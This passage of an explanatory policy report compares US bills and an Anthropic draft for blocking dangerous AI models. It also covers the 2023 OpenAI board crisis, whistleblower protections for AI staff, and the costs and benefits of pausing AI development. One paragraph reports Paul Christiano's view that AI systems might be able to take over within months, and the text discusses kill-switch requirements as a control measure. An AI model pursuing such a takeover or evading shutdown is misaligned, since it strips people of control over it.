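By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. None had become law. The table compares them with a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately. It draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and, for Anthropic's draft, on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

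| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government can stop one |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | If it is dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it seems unacceptably dangerous, before internal use or release |
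| Anthropic's draft, October | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these bills that requires companies to wait for approval. Under the others, a model may proceed unless somebody objects, so a regulator who is short of staff or information will let it through. When approval is required, the same shortage delays safe models instead. But the MONITOR Act requires approval only for release, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe that begins inside the company. The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use, and it would let a Commerce Department center limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

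*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican. The bill would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months, which is a long time given that Anthropic says six weeks is substantial. An order to stop a model also works only if the company can carry it out. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announces a separate bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.

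Anthropic's draft had a serious weakness as a rule for tail risks. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone would cause 8 million deaths in expectation, but a company's lawyers could argue that a danger so unlikely was neither foreseeable nor imminent. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei took a stronger position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said the government should have a defined procedure for blocking both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

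None of the summaries of these bills gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project supports the power to block models but expects the judgments to be disputed, because the science of assessing these risks is so poor. A regulator would face the same difficulty as the pathogen review boards and would have much less time for each decision.

### When staff or directors object

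In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power over management and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review later found that the dismissal had not been about product safety or the pace of development.

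The episode shows the obstacles a board would face in stopping a dangerous model, though it didn't test whether a board could do it. OpenAI's board had full legal authority, and three of the four directors who dismissed Altman were outsiders who held no shares in the company. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist and had a financial stake. But the board gave the staff little explanation, and many employees were about to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. A board that wants to halt a model will need evidence it can show to staff and investors, and preferably a rule that everyone accepted beforehand.

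Individual employees have less power and more to lose. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to:

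1. stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
2. let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. support a culture of open criticism;
4. not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them was legal. California's 2025 law partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. But it mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it protects reports made to the authorities or within the company, not to a newspaper. An engineer on another team who noticed a secret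 training run might have no protection under the law. The EU's AI Act extends Europe's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act.

Such laws matter more for a pause than for most regulation, because the people who carry out a training run know about it even if the company hides it from the public.

### The case against pausing

Amodei describes halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Another commenter on his announcement, Roger Dearnaley, illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose a company thinks the chance of disaster is 20 percent if it develops advanced AI quickly and 40 percent if a rival does. By its own estimate, the company would double the chance of disaster if it stopped and the rival did not.

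The same numbers show when stopping would be right. Suppose the company's pause persuades everyone else to pause with probability *q*, and a joint pause reduces the chance of disaster to 5 percent. Stopping is then the safer choice if

5*q* + 40(1 − *q*) < 20,

which requires *q* to be above about 57 percent. A pause by one company is unlikely to be that persuasive, so the argument against stopping alone is strong. It is much weaker against a pause that governments impose on everyone. It also relies on each company's opinion of its rivals. If the leaders of five companies all believe that the other four are more careless, at least four of them are wrong, and each has a reason to hurry.

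Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also called in November for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, waiting for rivals to agree may take too long.

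Delay also costs lives if AI would lead to cures. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year pause would cost 6 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would be worth that cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting project put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, so the pause would have to remove more than 60 percent of that risk to be worthwhile. The concerned group put the chance at 20 percent, so removing less than half a percent of that risk would be enough. People who disagree about a pause may therefore agree about the value of medicine and differ only about the danger. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for pausing.

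The remaining objection to a pause is that it would delay safety research, because researchers learn most from the newest models. This objection is weaker for a short pause, since researchers could keep studying current models, which Amodei now calls an almost endless source of insight. Some dangerous behavior may still appear only in more capable models. Anthropic's 14-day wait handles this problem better than a complete halt would, because it forbids only capabilities research. Safety researchers could have the new model to themselves for those two weeks.
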